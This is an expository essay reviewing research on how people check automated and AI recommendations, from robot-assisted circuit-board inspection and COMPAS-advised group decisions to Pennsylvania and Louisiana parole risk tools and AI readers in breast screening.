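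An AI system that issues a recommendation before anyone has looked at the case is in effect a first checker whose result is visible and usually right. In the chemical plant, the second person slackened most under this arrangement. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested it with a robot arm. They asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults, and analysed the results of 42 students. Half of these students worked alone. The other half received boards on which the robot had already marked defects in red, and had to find any it had missed and remove any wrong marks.

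The researchers had scripted the robot's marks. It found every defect in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five of the 24 in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five (85%), while students working with the robot found 3.30 (66%). The difference is not quite significant by the usual two-sided standard, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

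The two groups had searched equally large parts of the boards for equally long, and both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot paid less attention to what they revealed as they moved the mouse over the image. If so, a record of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, can look good even as the review gets worse. The 2016 study counted how many readings participants opened, so it may also have missed some of their loafing.

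Despite this loss, the human check was worth having. The robot alone found 91 of the 96 defects, or 95%, and students alone found about 80%. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and one student together found about 98%. They would have found about 99% if the student had been as attentive as someone working alone.

Neither the robot nor the scripted colleague in Cymek's image search ever marked a sound part as defective, so both experiments measured only omission errors. For a loan committee, it often matters more whether anyone will reject a confident but wrong recommendation. The NASA crews received such recommendations and failed to reject them more often than not.

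Nobody in the Berlin study worked with both a robot and a human colleague. A second human reviewer might check less carefully both because the machine is reliable and because someone else has already checked it. In the NASA baseline experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the instruments made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that people can hand responsibility to a machine much as they do to a colleague.

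Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, found that a language model does not necessarily make group members disengage, and that the effect depends on how they see and use it. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in June 2026, examined teams that checked published social-science research. Teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over teams without it and detected fewer major errors. A better model would make fewer errors, but if people respond to it as they did to the reliable colleagues in Berlin, they would also look less carefully for those that remain.

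### From the laboratory to real work

Most of this evidence comes from students who did an unfamiliar task for an hour or two. They may have been more careless than working staff because they had no career at stake and no professional training, or more careful because they knew researchers were watching. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Linda Onnasch, senior author on the circuit-board study, said the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek added that researchers would have to test skilled workers in their real workplaces to find out how big the problem is.

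Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, which is close to that test but without automation. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2020) covers 13 studies, three of them high quality. Only one of those three showed fewer errors with a double check.

In a later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses on children's wards. Nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but the second nurse rarely worked independently. In most cases the check was "primed", meaning that the second nurse had already received information that could influence the answer. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with a check by one nurse. Trained professionals treating patients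 thus had the same difficulty as the students, although giving a medicine is very different from supervising a machine.

The experiments were also small, and a study with about 20 people in each group can miss a useful improvement. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and reported that none showed two people detecting errors better than one. Nine small studies that find no difference do not prove that none exists. Two of the nine concerned aviation and three concerned chemical manufacturing, so the review probably counts several of the experiments described here. In Cymek's later image searches, pairs found far more than single people, which shows that the result depends on the task and on how the two people share it.

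The tasks should also have favoured the second person because the answers were easy to check. In the NASA simulator and the chemical plant, anyone who looked at the instruments, which never failed, would know at once whether the automation was right, so a missed error meant that somebody had not looked or had not paid attention. A loan officer has no such instrument, and she can read every page of the bakery's application, including the insurer's letter, and still be unsure whether the bakery will repay. Feedback on individual work can make her read the file, but she must still decide what to conclude from it, and a second officer who has read it just as carefully may be equally unsure.

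## Small groups discussing a prediction of reoffending

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who saw the same AI advice on whether a defendant would reoffend, a prediction that is hard to check. The researchers registered their plan for the experiment in advance.

### Six defendants and a chat room

The 326 participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. For each case, they read eight facts about a real defendant from Broward County, Florida, including age, race, criminal record and current charge. They also saw whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool used by several US states, predicted that the defendant would reoffend within two years. The profiles dated from 2013 and 2014, so the researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended.

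Participants first practised alone on eight defendants, learning the true outcome after each. COMPAS was right on five of the eight and the participants did about equally well, so they had good reason to know the tool was fallible. They then judged six more defendants without feedback, earning $0.40 for each correct answer. The researchers drew these six from 30 profiles, of which COMPAS got 56.7% right. Some participants worked alone, while others joined a group of three, discussed each case in a text chat and had to settle on one answer before moving on.

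Many groups lost a member who dropped out or stopped responding, which left 49 trios and 43 pairs. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 had been due to join a group that failed to form, so the assignment was not fully random. Individuals and group members had performed similarly during practice, which makes a large bias unlikely.

### More agreement, similar accuracy

Groups agreed with COMPAS on 73% of cases, compared with 60% for individuals. Groups rejected its answer less often than individuals did, both when it was wrong (32% of the time, compared with 47%) and when it was right (24%, compared with 37%). All three differences were statistically significant.

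The two changes almost cancelled out. Groups were right on 57.8% of cases and individuals on 55.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported test result implies that working in a group could do anything from lowering accuracy by about four percentage points to raising it by about nine. The table applies the measured rates to 100 cases. Its totals differ slightly from the reported accuracies because the rates are averages over people or groups.

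| Who decides | Errors caught (of 43) | False overrides (of 57) | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS alone | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| One person | 20 | 21 | 44 |
| A group of two or three | 14 | 14 | 43 |

Neither individual nor group review clearly improved on COMPAS alone. Compared with one person, a group missed six more of the tool's errors but wrongly overrode it seven fewer times. A court that wanted review mainly to catch the tool's errors would have done better with a single reviewer.

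The cases were hard. In a pilot without AI advice, people were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, and agreed with COMPAS on 42.3% of cases. These figures imply that unaided people disagreed with about 56% of COMPAS's wrong predictions and 59% of its correct ones, so their disagreement did not indicate that COMPAS was wrong. In the main experiment, discussion made people defer to the advice more often but did not make them better at choosing when to defer. Individuals rejected wrong advice ten percentage points more often than correct advice, and for groups, the gap was eight points.

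The design also removed one of the main reasons for having a discussion. Every member saw the same eight facts, so nobody could bring up something the others didn't know, like the insurer's letter. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 81 teams whose members held different facts. Teams with an AI member that held all the information decided better than human-only teams. Teams whose AI member held only part of it did no better, and some of their members came to mistrust the AI. The experiment did not compare teams with individuals.

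### Confidence, fairness and credit

After each case, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Individuals were much less confident when they went against COMPAS, but groups were not. When rejecting wrong advice, group members averaged 4.09 and individuals 3.81. This difference was only just significant, and the other three comparisons of confidence showed no significant difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups overturn the tool when one member feels strongly that it is wrong. Groups may instead reject advice only when the case looks clear to most members, which would leave them with fewer but easier rejections.

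Groups were also fairer by one measure, the difference in accuracy between white and Black defendants. Individuals were right on 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 percentage points less often than on white defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. This is encouraging because COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending far more often for Black defendants in these cases. But the gap narrowed partly because groups were less accurate on white defendants, at 58.7% compared with about 62% for individuals. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on two other main measures of fairness, including one that compared pairs of defendants identical in everything but race.

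At the end, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision among themselves, their teammates and the AI model, COMPAS. Relative to an equal share for each party, group members gave themselves slightly less credit for correct decisions than individuals did, and gave COMPAS slightly more. Blame for wrong decisions did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that groups shift blame onto COMPAS. However, an equal share of the blame is only a third for a group member, compared with half for someone working alone with COMPAS.

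### How the groups used the AI's answer

By default, every chat opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated COMPAS's prediction. Many groups started their discussion from that prediction. One member's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction", and another's said that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. People working alone saw the prediction beside the defendant's profile but had no bot to repeat it, so the extra reminder might explain part of the difference in reliance between groups and individuals.

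Members also used COMPAS to back up opinions they had formed from the profile. One argued that a defendant with no record in 42 years would not reoffend, and added that COMPAS predicted the same. Anyone who disagreed would have had to argue against both the member's reasoning and the prediction, although COMPAS had been wrong on three of the eight practice cases.

Other groups used the prediction to settle disagreements. In one, three members were discussing a man charged with stealing a car. One thought he might reoffend, another thought he would not, and the third suggested that since they could not agree, they should "just go with the machine". The first member then said they were unsure and would accept whatever the others thought. Nobody had given a reason to believe that COMPAS was right about this man.

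Discussion sometimes worked as its supporters hope. In the group that began with "could go either way", a second member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile. The other two agreed, and the group overturned the prediction. Some participants reminded their group of COMPAS's mistakes in the practice round, while some groups never mentioned COMPAS. Chiang and colleagues give examples of these patterns but don't count them, so we can't tell how often groups settled close calls by following COMPAS.

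### How much a tiebreaker could explain

A simple calculation, which is not a finding of the experiment, illustrates how large an effect tie-breaking alone could have. It assumes that each group member votes independently, rejecting wrong advice 47% of the time and correct advice 37% of the time, as individuals did. It also assumes that trios follow the majority, and that pairs follow their shared answer when they agree and COMPAS when they disagree.

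A trio then rejects wrong advice with probability

3 × 0.47² − 2 × 0.47³ = 45.5%.

A pair rejects it only if both members do, which has probability 0.47² = 22.1%. The table gives the results for both kinds of advice, and its third calculated row is weighted for 49 trios and 43 pairs.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person, measured | 47% | 37% |
| Trio with majority vote, calculated | 45.5% | 30.9% |
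| Pair with COMPAS as tiebreaker, calculated | 22.1% | 13.7% |
| All groups, calculated | 34.6% | 22.9% |
| All groups, measured | 32% | 24% |

The calculated rates are close to the measured ones, so voting with COMPAS as tiebreaker could explain most of the groups' extra reliance, even if no member changed their mind to match the others. This explanation requires conformity only from a lone dissenter in a trio, and the rules required someone to give way before a divided group could continue.

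Most of the effect comes from the pairs. If they had settled their ties by coin toss, the groups would have rejected 46% of wrong advice, almost the same as individuals. When a pair always follows the AI in a tie, both people must object to overturn its advice. An organisation adopts the same rule, perhaps without noticing, when it asks two reviewers to agree and lets the AI recommendation stand if they don't.

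Several of the calculation's assumptions are doubtful. It treats the 43 pairs as pairs from the first case, though some may have lost a third member later. It assumes that ties always go to COMPAS and majorities always win, but the trio discussing the car thief went with the machine because one member wavered. It also assumes that all wrong predictions are equally easy to reject. If people reject half of them 67% of the time and the other half 27% of the time, the average is still 47%, but the calculated rate for groups rises from 35% to 37%, which would leave slightly more for conformity or anchoring to explain. Sampling error matters more, because the difference between the calculated and measured rates has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Conformity could therefore still have a substantial effect, or discussion could have prevented some errors.

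One of the experiment's results fits the calculation badly. Before the main task, participants judged eight nearly identical defendants who differed in race and in the seriousness of the charge. Chiang and colleagues classed a group as diverse if each member leaned in the opposite direction from every other member on at least one of these features. A pair meets this definition more easily than a trio, in which all three pairings must differ. The diverse groups were therefore probably mostly pairs, and their members should have disagreed more often. If ties went to COMPAS, these groups should have agreed with it more than the others. Instead they agreed on 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the rest.

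The diverse groups were no more accurate than the others. They also treated defendants who differed only in race less equally, tending to rate the Black defendant as lower risk. However, only 13 of the 92 groups were diverse, and Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

Reporting results separately for pairs and trios would be a good first test. If ties explain the effect, pairs should reject wrong advice far less often than trios, whereas general pressure to agree with the machine should make both reject it less often. Collecting private votes before and after the chat would be better still, because they would show who changed their answer and whether the group had been split. Researchers could also count how often split groups cited COMPAS before agreeing.

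### Pairs that give outside advice too little weight

Earlier research on advice from other people suggests the opposite. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller had individuals and pairs estimate percentages, then showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. Individuals gave the outside estimate a weight of about 32%, and pairs only about 20%. If the first estimate was 40% and the advice was 60%, an individual would typically move to about 46% and a pair to 44%.

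The pairs gave the advice less weight than individuals did, and their greater confidence in their own estimates statistically accounted for the difference. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had weighted the advice as heavily as individuals did.

Critics objected that pairs were right to discount outside advice. If a pair's estimate combines two opinions, one outside opinion should count for a third, compared with half for a person working alone. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that their pairs had talked before either member committed to an answer, so the two opinions were not independent. The pairs' joint estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, while averaging two people's separate estimates would have given an error of 34.4 points. The researchers calculated that a pair should have given an individual's advice a weight of 52.9%. On this evidence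 the pairs' extra confidence was unjustified, though it would be reasonable in groups whose members first judge the case separately.

Two newer experiments with AI advice also found groups that kept their own answers. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 individuals and six groups of four. Everyone answered alone first. A simulated AI then gave advice, which was right on 13 of the puzzles. Some groups saw the advice before their discussion and others after it. Groups relied on the AI less than individuals did and performed better, the reverse of the pattern with COMPAS. Six groups are too few to measure the difference well, and a logic puzzle has an answer that one member can prove to the rest.

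*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied nine teams of experienced trivia players in a tournament. On questions they answered jointly, teams agreed on a first answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. The first answer was right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI suggestion 59.4%, and the final answer 81.7%. Teams kept 98% of their correct first answers, and gave one up for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases.

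That 1.7% counts only questions that the team had first answered correctly, so it is not comparable with the 68% over-reliance of the COMPAS groups. On about half the questions, the trivia teams had no answer or little confidence in the one they had. They adopted an AI answer on 96.3% of these questions, although the AI was right on only 73.4% of them. The tournament also had no individuals working alone with the AI, so it cannot show how much the other players contributed.

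Agreement from a machine could also entrench a team's mistake. When one of the two systems gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, teams did not switch 64.5% of the time. This resembles the COMPAS chats in which a member cited the machine's agreement as a further argument.

### Why the order may matter

The results most likely conflict because the advice came at different points. Minson and Mueller's pairs had agreed on an estimate before they saw anyone else's, so the advice challenged their agreement. Working together makes people more confident in their own answer. The COMPAS groups saw the prediction first, so it was one of the answers they could agree on. Working together can then make people more confident in the prediction, or they can use it as a convenient way to end an argument.

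An INSEAD working paper, *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, supports this explanation with two laboratory experiments on teams making predictions. When advice came early, teams adopted it more readily and made less effort to work out together how the facts of a problem related to the outcome. Early advice improved decisions overall but lowered performance when the algorithm was poor. A group that sees good advice late may therefore make too little use of it, as Minson and Mueller's pairs did.

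Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the trivia teams settled on an answer first and still took the AI's suggestion almost every time they were unsure. A group's confidence in its own answer also seems to matter, and people judging reoffending had little reason to be confident. The answer format may also have played a part. The COMPAS pairs had to answer yes or no, so they could not compromise the way two people estimating a percentage can, and they had more need of a tiebreaker.

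An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same cases to individuals and groups and varying when each sees the advice. Natali and colleagues varied the timing for groups, but had only six groups. Chiang and colleagues' participants were anonymous laypeople who met once. Members of a real parole board know their colleagues, have experience in the work and are held responsible for the people they release. These differences might make them more willing to overrule a forecast, or more anxious to have one that supports their decision.

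## A parole board given machine-learning forecasts

In 2012, Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts of re-arrest. During the changeover, some forecasts reached the board before the hearing and others came too late, so researchers could compare decisions made with and without them. The decision-makers were experienced professionals, unlike the strangers who discussed COMPAS predictions online.

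### Where the forecasts came from

Parole is supervised release from prison before a sentence ends. In September 2008, after people on parole shot and killed two police officers, Pennsylvania's governor called for a review of the state's parole system. The US National Institute of Justice later paid for new risk tools, and Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on them with the parole board from 2010. Berk then evaluated the tools he had helped to build in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2016).

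The tool is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. For each prisoner, each tree votes for one of three outcomes (a violent arrest, a nonviolent arrest or no arrest), and the outcome with the most votes becomes the forecast. The board also received a reliability level based on the share of trees that voted for the forecast: low below 40%, medium from 40% to 50%, and high above 50%. This level measures how consistently the algorithm reaches the same answer, not how often the answer is right.

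Board members helped design the tool by choosing which crimes counted as violent and how heavily to weigh each kind of error, according to *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions* (2017), the journal version of the evaluation. If members regard a missed violent crime as far worse than a false alarm, the tool will forecast violence for many people who would never commit any, so a careful board should release some people despite a forecast of violence.

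### How the members vote

The Pennsylvania Parole Board's handbook, *Parole 101*, says most releases need yes votes from both members of a panel, which is made up of two board members or one board member and one hearing examiner. State law, reproduced by FindLaw, lets a panel act without meeting, so the two may never discuss the case. If they disagree, another board member casts the deciding vote, so the decision is in effect a majority of three.

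For murder, sex offences and some other serious crimes, a majority of the Pennsylvania Parole Board's nine members must agree to a release. The board's *Resolution No. 2023-01* (2023) lets a panel of two refuse parole in these cases. Overruling an unfavourable forecast therefore takes five people, compared with two for a favourable one. A single hearing examiner can release nonviolent prisoners who qualify for a programme that shortens their minimum sentence.

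These are the current rules. Berk's evaluation gives only the board's final decisions, so it can't show whether members influenced one another or how often a third person had to settle a case.

### Forecasts that came too late

When a board refuses parole to somebody with a forecast of violence, the decision alone doesn't show whether the forecast made a difference, because the board might have refused anyway. Berk also had forecasts for prisoners whose hearings had taken place without them, so he could measure how often the board's decisions agreed with forecasts it hadn't seen.

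The method works only if the delay was unrelated to the prisoner. Berk attributes most delays to data that were not ready by the hearing date, and the two groups were alike on many measures. Among 35,842 cases, 46% of each group were Black, and both groups averaged 27 on the board's standard risk questionnaire. But 54% of prisoners with forecasts had a "violent" flag, meaning they were in prison for a violent offence, compared with 34% of those without forecasts. Staff had prioritised flagged prisoners while introducing the system. Prisoners with forecasts also had fewer earlier convictions, averaging 3.8 compared with 5.3, although Berk treats the groups as similar apart from the flag.

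*An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016), a longer report on the project, raises two further difficulties. Hearing examiners, who interviewed only nonviolent prisoners, did not join the scheme until March 2013, so the groups may have differed in who decided the cases as well as in what those people saw. The reports also give different dates for the comparison. Berk places it in the second half of 2012, while Berk and Fink describe interviews from October 2012 to July 2014. Over the longer period, changes in the board's membership or caseload could have affected the results more.

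The main results concern 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing. The board released 62% of those without forecasts and 58% of those with them. The flag may explain part of the difference. The board released 52% of prisoners with a violent conviction and 62% of the others, so if the share with a violent conviction were 20 percentage points higher in the group with forecasts, that alone would lower the group's release rate by about two points.

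### Neither rubber-stamping nor indifference

Berk dealt with the imbalance by reporting flagged and unflagged prisoners separately. The table gives the share of prisoners the board released when the forecast had high reliability.

| Forecast | No violent flag, forecast withheld | No violent flag, forecast seen | Violent flag, forecast withheld | Violent flag, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
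| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |

The board released about two in five of the prisoners with a forecast of violence. Among prisoners with a forecast of no arrest, it refused parole to 27% of those who were unflagged and 40% of those who were flagged. A board that rubber-stamped the forecasts would have released almost nobody in the first group and almost everybody in the second.

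The board doesn't seem to have ignored the forecasts either. Among unflagged prisoners with a forecast of violence, it released 54% when it had not seen the forecast and 39% when it had. For low-reliability forecasts of violence, the release rate was 59% without the forecast and 64% with it, so members apparently paid attention to the reliability level.

The board's response to flagged prisoners hardly changed, probably because their convictions had already made members wary. A forecast of violence adds little to what members know about a man serving time for robbery, but much more if he is serving time for theft.

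Some figures don't fit this explanation. Among flagged prisoners with a medium-reliability forecast of violence, the board released 61% when it hadn't seen the forecast and 43% when it had. The 61% is oddly high and may come from a small number of prisoners, but Berk doesn't say how many prisoners each percentage covers. If there were 100 in each group, even the drop from 54% to 39% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Berk stresses how little changed. The board favoured people with a forecast of no arrest whether or not it had seen the forecast, because its files already contained much of the same information.

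Berk and Fink's figures also allow a rough comparison with review by one person, because they report separately on nonviolent prisoners eligible for faster parole, whom hearing examiners interviewed. Among the unflagged prisoners in this group, a high-reliability forecast of violence was associated with a drop in releases from 84% to 71%, close to the 15-point drop at ordinary first hearings. But releases of those with a forecast of nonviolent arrest rose from 76% to 86%, which no sensible use of the forecast would produce. Swings of ten points can evidently arise from chance or from differences between cases, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether panels respond differently from individuals, and the 15-point drop itself is only suggestive.

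Berk also looked for changes in individual decisions. He trained a random forest to imitate the board when it had forecasts, then applied it to prisoners whose cases the board had decided without them. The model projected release for 48% of the prisoners the board had refused and refusal for 17% of those it had released, reversing about 29% of decisions overall. But the model misclassified about 30% of the board's decisions anyway, so the reversals may just be model errors. Berk warns against taking the figures literally. Berk and Fink made a fairer comparison between two models, one for decisions with forecasts and one for decisions without. Their predictions differed in about 13% of cases.

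### Did re-arrests fall?

To estimate the effect on crime, Berk followed 10,381 people for two years after their release. He compared releases in 2011 and 2012 with those in 2013, using a method called regression discontinuity, which fits a trend over time and looks for a sudden jump when the forecasts arrived. For violent crime, the equation is

log(p(violent arrest) / p(no arrest)) = β₀ + β₁ × After + β₂ × Date,

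where p means probability, and After is 0 before most hearings had forecasts and 1 from then on. The estimate of β₁ was −0.42. Since e raised to −0.42 is 0.66, the odds of a violent arrest compared with no arrest fell by about a third. For nonviolent arrests, the odds fell by 19%. From the rates just before the change, this works out at about 10 fewer people arrested for violent crime and 40 fewer for nonviolent crime in every 1,000 released.

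The board's decisions changed so little that it is hard to see how they reduced arrests. In Berk's projection, prisoners whose decisions changed from refusal to release were forecast to be violent about as often as those whose decisions changed from release to refusal, yet arrests fell proportionally most for violent crime. Berk accepts that the result may look too good to be true, but replies that the decisions came from the first months of the scheme, while the arrest data covered a longer period. That reply is weaker if the decisions continued until July 2014, as Berk and Fink report.

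The method itself also has difficulties here:

- The forecasts arrived gradually over six months, so there was no single date at which a jump should appear. This probably makes the estimate too small.
- The date and the before-and-after variable had a correlation above 0.8. Berk and Fink found that small changes in the assumed trend could substantially alter the size of the estimate.
- Other changes at about the same time could have reduced arrests. A reviewer of the journal article raised the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a programme of criminal-justice reforms.

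Results for other prisoners were less encouraging. Berk and Fink found no significant effect among nonviolent prisoners eligible for faster parole, people the board had previously refused, or people who had failed on parole before. For those who had failed before, the estimated odds of arrest for a violent crime while under supervision rose by 66%, though this too could have been chance. Across all prisoners, the odds of arrest fell significantly, by 34% for violent crimes and 9% for nonviolent ones. A simple plot of all re-arrests showed a change of direction that Berk and Fink call "hardly exciting".

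Even if the fall is real, the forecasts may not be the only cause. Berk's team spent a lot of time explaining to board members how to assess risk, and he suggests that these discussions may have led the members to examine cases more closely. Training also helped the NASA crews, who followed fewer wrong directives after learning about automation bias.

### Would the forecasts alone have done better?

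Berk reports that 58% of people released at a first hearing were arrested within two years. He projects that the figure would have been about 27% if the board had released only people with a forecast of no arrest. The comparison is not a clean test of the board, even though the projected rate using the tool alone is about half the actual rate.

A board can always lower the re-arrest rate by releasing fewer people, so a fair test would hold the number released constant. Berk doesn't say how many people the tool would have released. The 58% is also hard to reconcile with the base rates elsewhere in his paper, which are 3.6% for violent arrests and 29% for nonviolent ones, or about 33% in total. If 33% is the right starting point, the projected improvement is six points instead of 31.

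No one can observe whether a prisoner who was refused parole would have reoffended if released. Some prisoners with a forecast of no arrest may have been refused for good reasons that the data didn't include, such as a threat made during the interview. Releasing them based on the tool's forecasts might have produced worse results than projected.

Besides predicting arrests, the board must by law consider the nature of the offence, the victim's testimony and the views of the judge and prosecutor. A refusal on those grounds may be legitimate even if the prisoner is unlikely to reoffend. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) uses machine learning to estimate the adverse effects of New York parole decisions that were not based on risk.

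### Pennsylvania's newer guidelines

The board was still using the forecasts in 2019, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *DOC Parolee Homicides Review* (2019). Since January 2023, however, risk under the state's parole guidelines has been measured with the LSI-R, an older questionnaire that Berk had found much less accurate than the random forest.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Parole Guidelines* (2022) combine this risk level with a preparedness score of up to 11 points. Seven of those points are based on prison records, such as whether the prisoner completed required programmes. The other four depend on what the decision-makers judge after the interview, including whether the prisoner accepts responsibility.

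The guidelines recommend refusal for anyone with seven points or fewer and release for anyone with ten or eleven. Risk changes the recommendation only at eight or nine points. Even a low-risk prisoner with perfect records therefore needs at least one point from the interview to be recommended for release. The board may depart from the recommendation but must record its reasons.

### Louisiana puts the score first

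Louisiana has given its risk score much more power. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) lets the board consider parole only for prisoners whom an approved tool rates as low risk, and requires every member of the panel to vote yes. Under the earlier law, a low-risk rating was one of the conditions for release by two votes out of three, and prisoners who did not meet the conditions could still be released by a unanimous vote.

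The tool, TIGER, was meant to help prison staff decide who needed counselling, treatment or job training. ProPublica reported in April 2025 that it relies mostly on facts prisoners cannot change, such as their age at first arrest, and does not factor in their efforts to reform in prison. Seven criminal-justice experts said no other state used risk scores to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners from parole.

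ProPublica describes two men with the same moderate rating and similar criminal records. At Alonzo Allen's hearing in 2021, the prison warden praised his work to overcome addiction, a board member asked whether TIGER might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was due for a hearing in September 2024, but officials cancelled it because of his rating. Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend. But his hearing let the board consider evidence that TIGER left out, which it couldn't do for Alexander.

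If TIGER wrongly rates someone as moderate or high risk, the board can no longer catch the error. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, are rated moderate or high risk, although not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. The board can still catch the opposite error, a low rating for someone dangerous, and any one panel member can then block the release.

When parole requires a unanimous vote, the strictest panel member decides the outcome. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports that two of the seven board members voted for release in only about 21% of cases, while the chair did so nearly twice as often. In July 2025, one member of a three-person panel voted against releasing Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for armed robbery, and he stayed in prison. The voting policy of the Louisiana Board of Pardons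 and Committee on Parole (2025) requires only a majority to send someone back to prison.

In the two years to January 2026, the board paroled 185 people, compared with 858 in the previous two years. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the earlier release rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so the board also became less willing to release the people it saw.

These figures do not isolate the effect of TIGER. The same law raised the required period of good conduct in prison from one year to three, and a new governor has appointed five of the seven board members. The board's executive director also says that reforms in 2017 had temporarily increased the number of people eligible for release, and that more of the remaining prisoners had committed violent or sexual offences. The most direct measure is the board's count of hearings cancelled because of risk scores, which was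 at least 70 between August 1 and December 13, 2024. That count would not include prisoners who knew their rating and never applied.

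## Breast-screening panels that rule on an AI's findings

Breast screening leaves a fuller record than parole, where a board never learns how the prisoners it refused would have behaved outside. A cancer that a panel overlooks usually comes to light later, through symptoms or at the woman's next screening, so researchers can count both the false alarms a panel removes and the cancers it wrongly dismisses.

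### From two readings to one decision

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. Two trained readers examine each woman's images, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If neither wants a recall, she waits for her next invitation. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a panel, often of two readers, looks at the images again and makes the final decision. Some NHS centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall.

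Sweden, Norway and Germany use a similar procedure called a consensus meeting. In Norway, each reader scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the case to the meeting. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), 7.2% of Norwegian examinations went to a meeting in 2024 and 3.2% led to a recall, so more than half of the cases discussed did not lead to a recall.

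At the first stage, either reader can flag a case, which catches many cancers but also produces many false alarms. The panel's job is to remove the false alarms. It can wrongly dismiss cancers that a reader flagged and, like any escalation panel, cannot catch those that both readers missed.

### An AI in place of the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested an AI as one of the two readers on past mammograms of 50,000 women, 25,000 from each of two London screening centres. Google, whose staff were among the paper's authors, made the AI. It draws boxes around suspicious areas and recommends a recall if any box scores above a threshold set for that centre. It could not process 8.7% of the cases, such as those of women with implants or extra images, and 45,602 women remained in the analysis.

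The researchers compared two arms, and every woman was in both. The human arm used the decisions that two readers had made at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Centre 1's rules required arbitration only for disagreements, and centre 2's required it for every case that either reader had flagged.

This produced 8,732 arbitrations, which 22 experienced readers carried out afresh in pairs. They first looked at the new images and any from the previous screening. Then they saw the first reader's opinion together with either the second reader's opinion or the AI's boxes, and agreed on a decision. They knew which cases involved the AI and that their decisions would not affect the women's care.

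The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the mammogram, and 723 women met that definition. The original screening found 352 of the cancers, and the next round found 235. The other 136 were interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Many of the cancers found after the original screening were hard or impossible to see at the time, so even a good process would recall only about half of the 723 women.

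### What the panels removed and what they lost

The table gives results before and after arbitration, calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report. False recalls are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Who decides | Women with cancer recalled (of 723) | False recalls (of 44,879) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 437 | 3,100 |
| First reader and AI, either can recall | 473 | 5,300 |
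| First reader and AI, then a panel | 356 | 1,400 |
| Two human readers, either can recall | 403 | 3,900 |
| Two human readers, then a panel | 347 | 1,600 |

In the AI arm, the panels raised specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, from 88.2% to 96.8%, which prevented about 3,900 false recalls. The final result was at least as good as with two human readers. The AI arm recalled nine more women with cancer, a difference that could be due to chance, and slightly fewer women without it.

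But arbitration removed most of the AI's main advantage. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had between them flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, about twice as many as two human readers. After arbitration, these shares fell to 8.8% and 8.1%, compared with 5.9% and 5.5% in the human arm.

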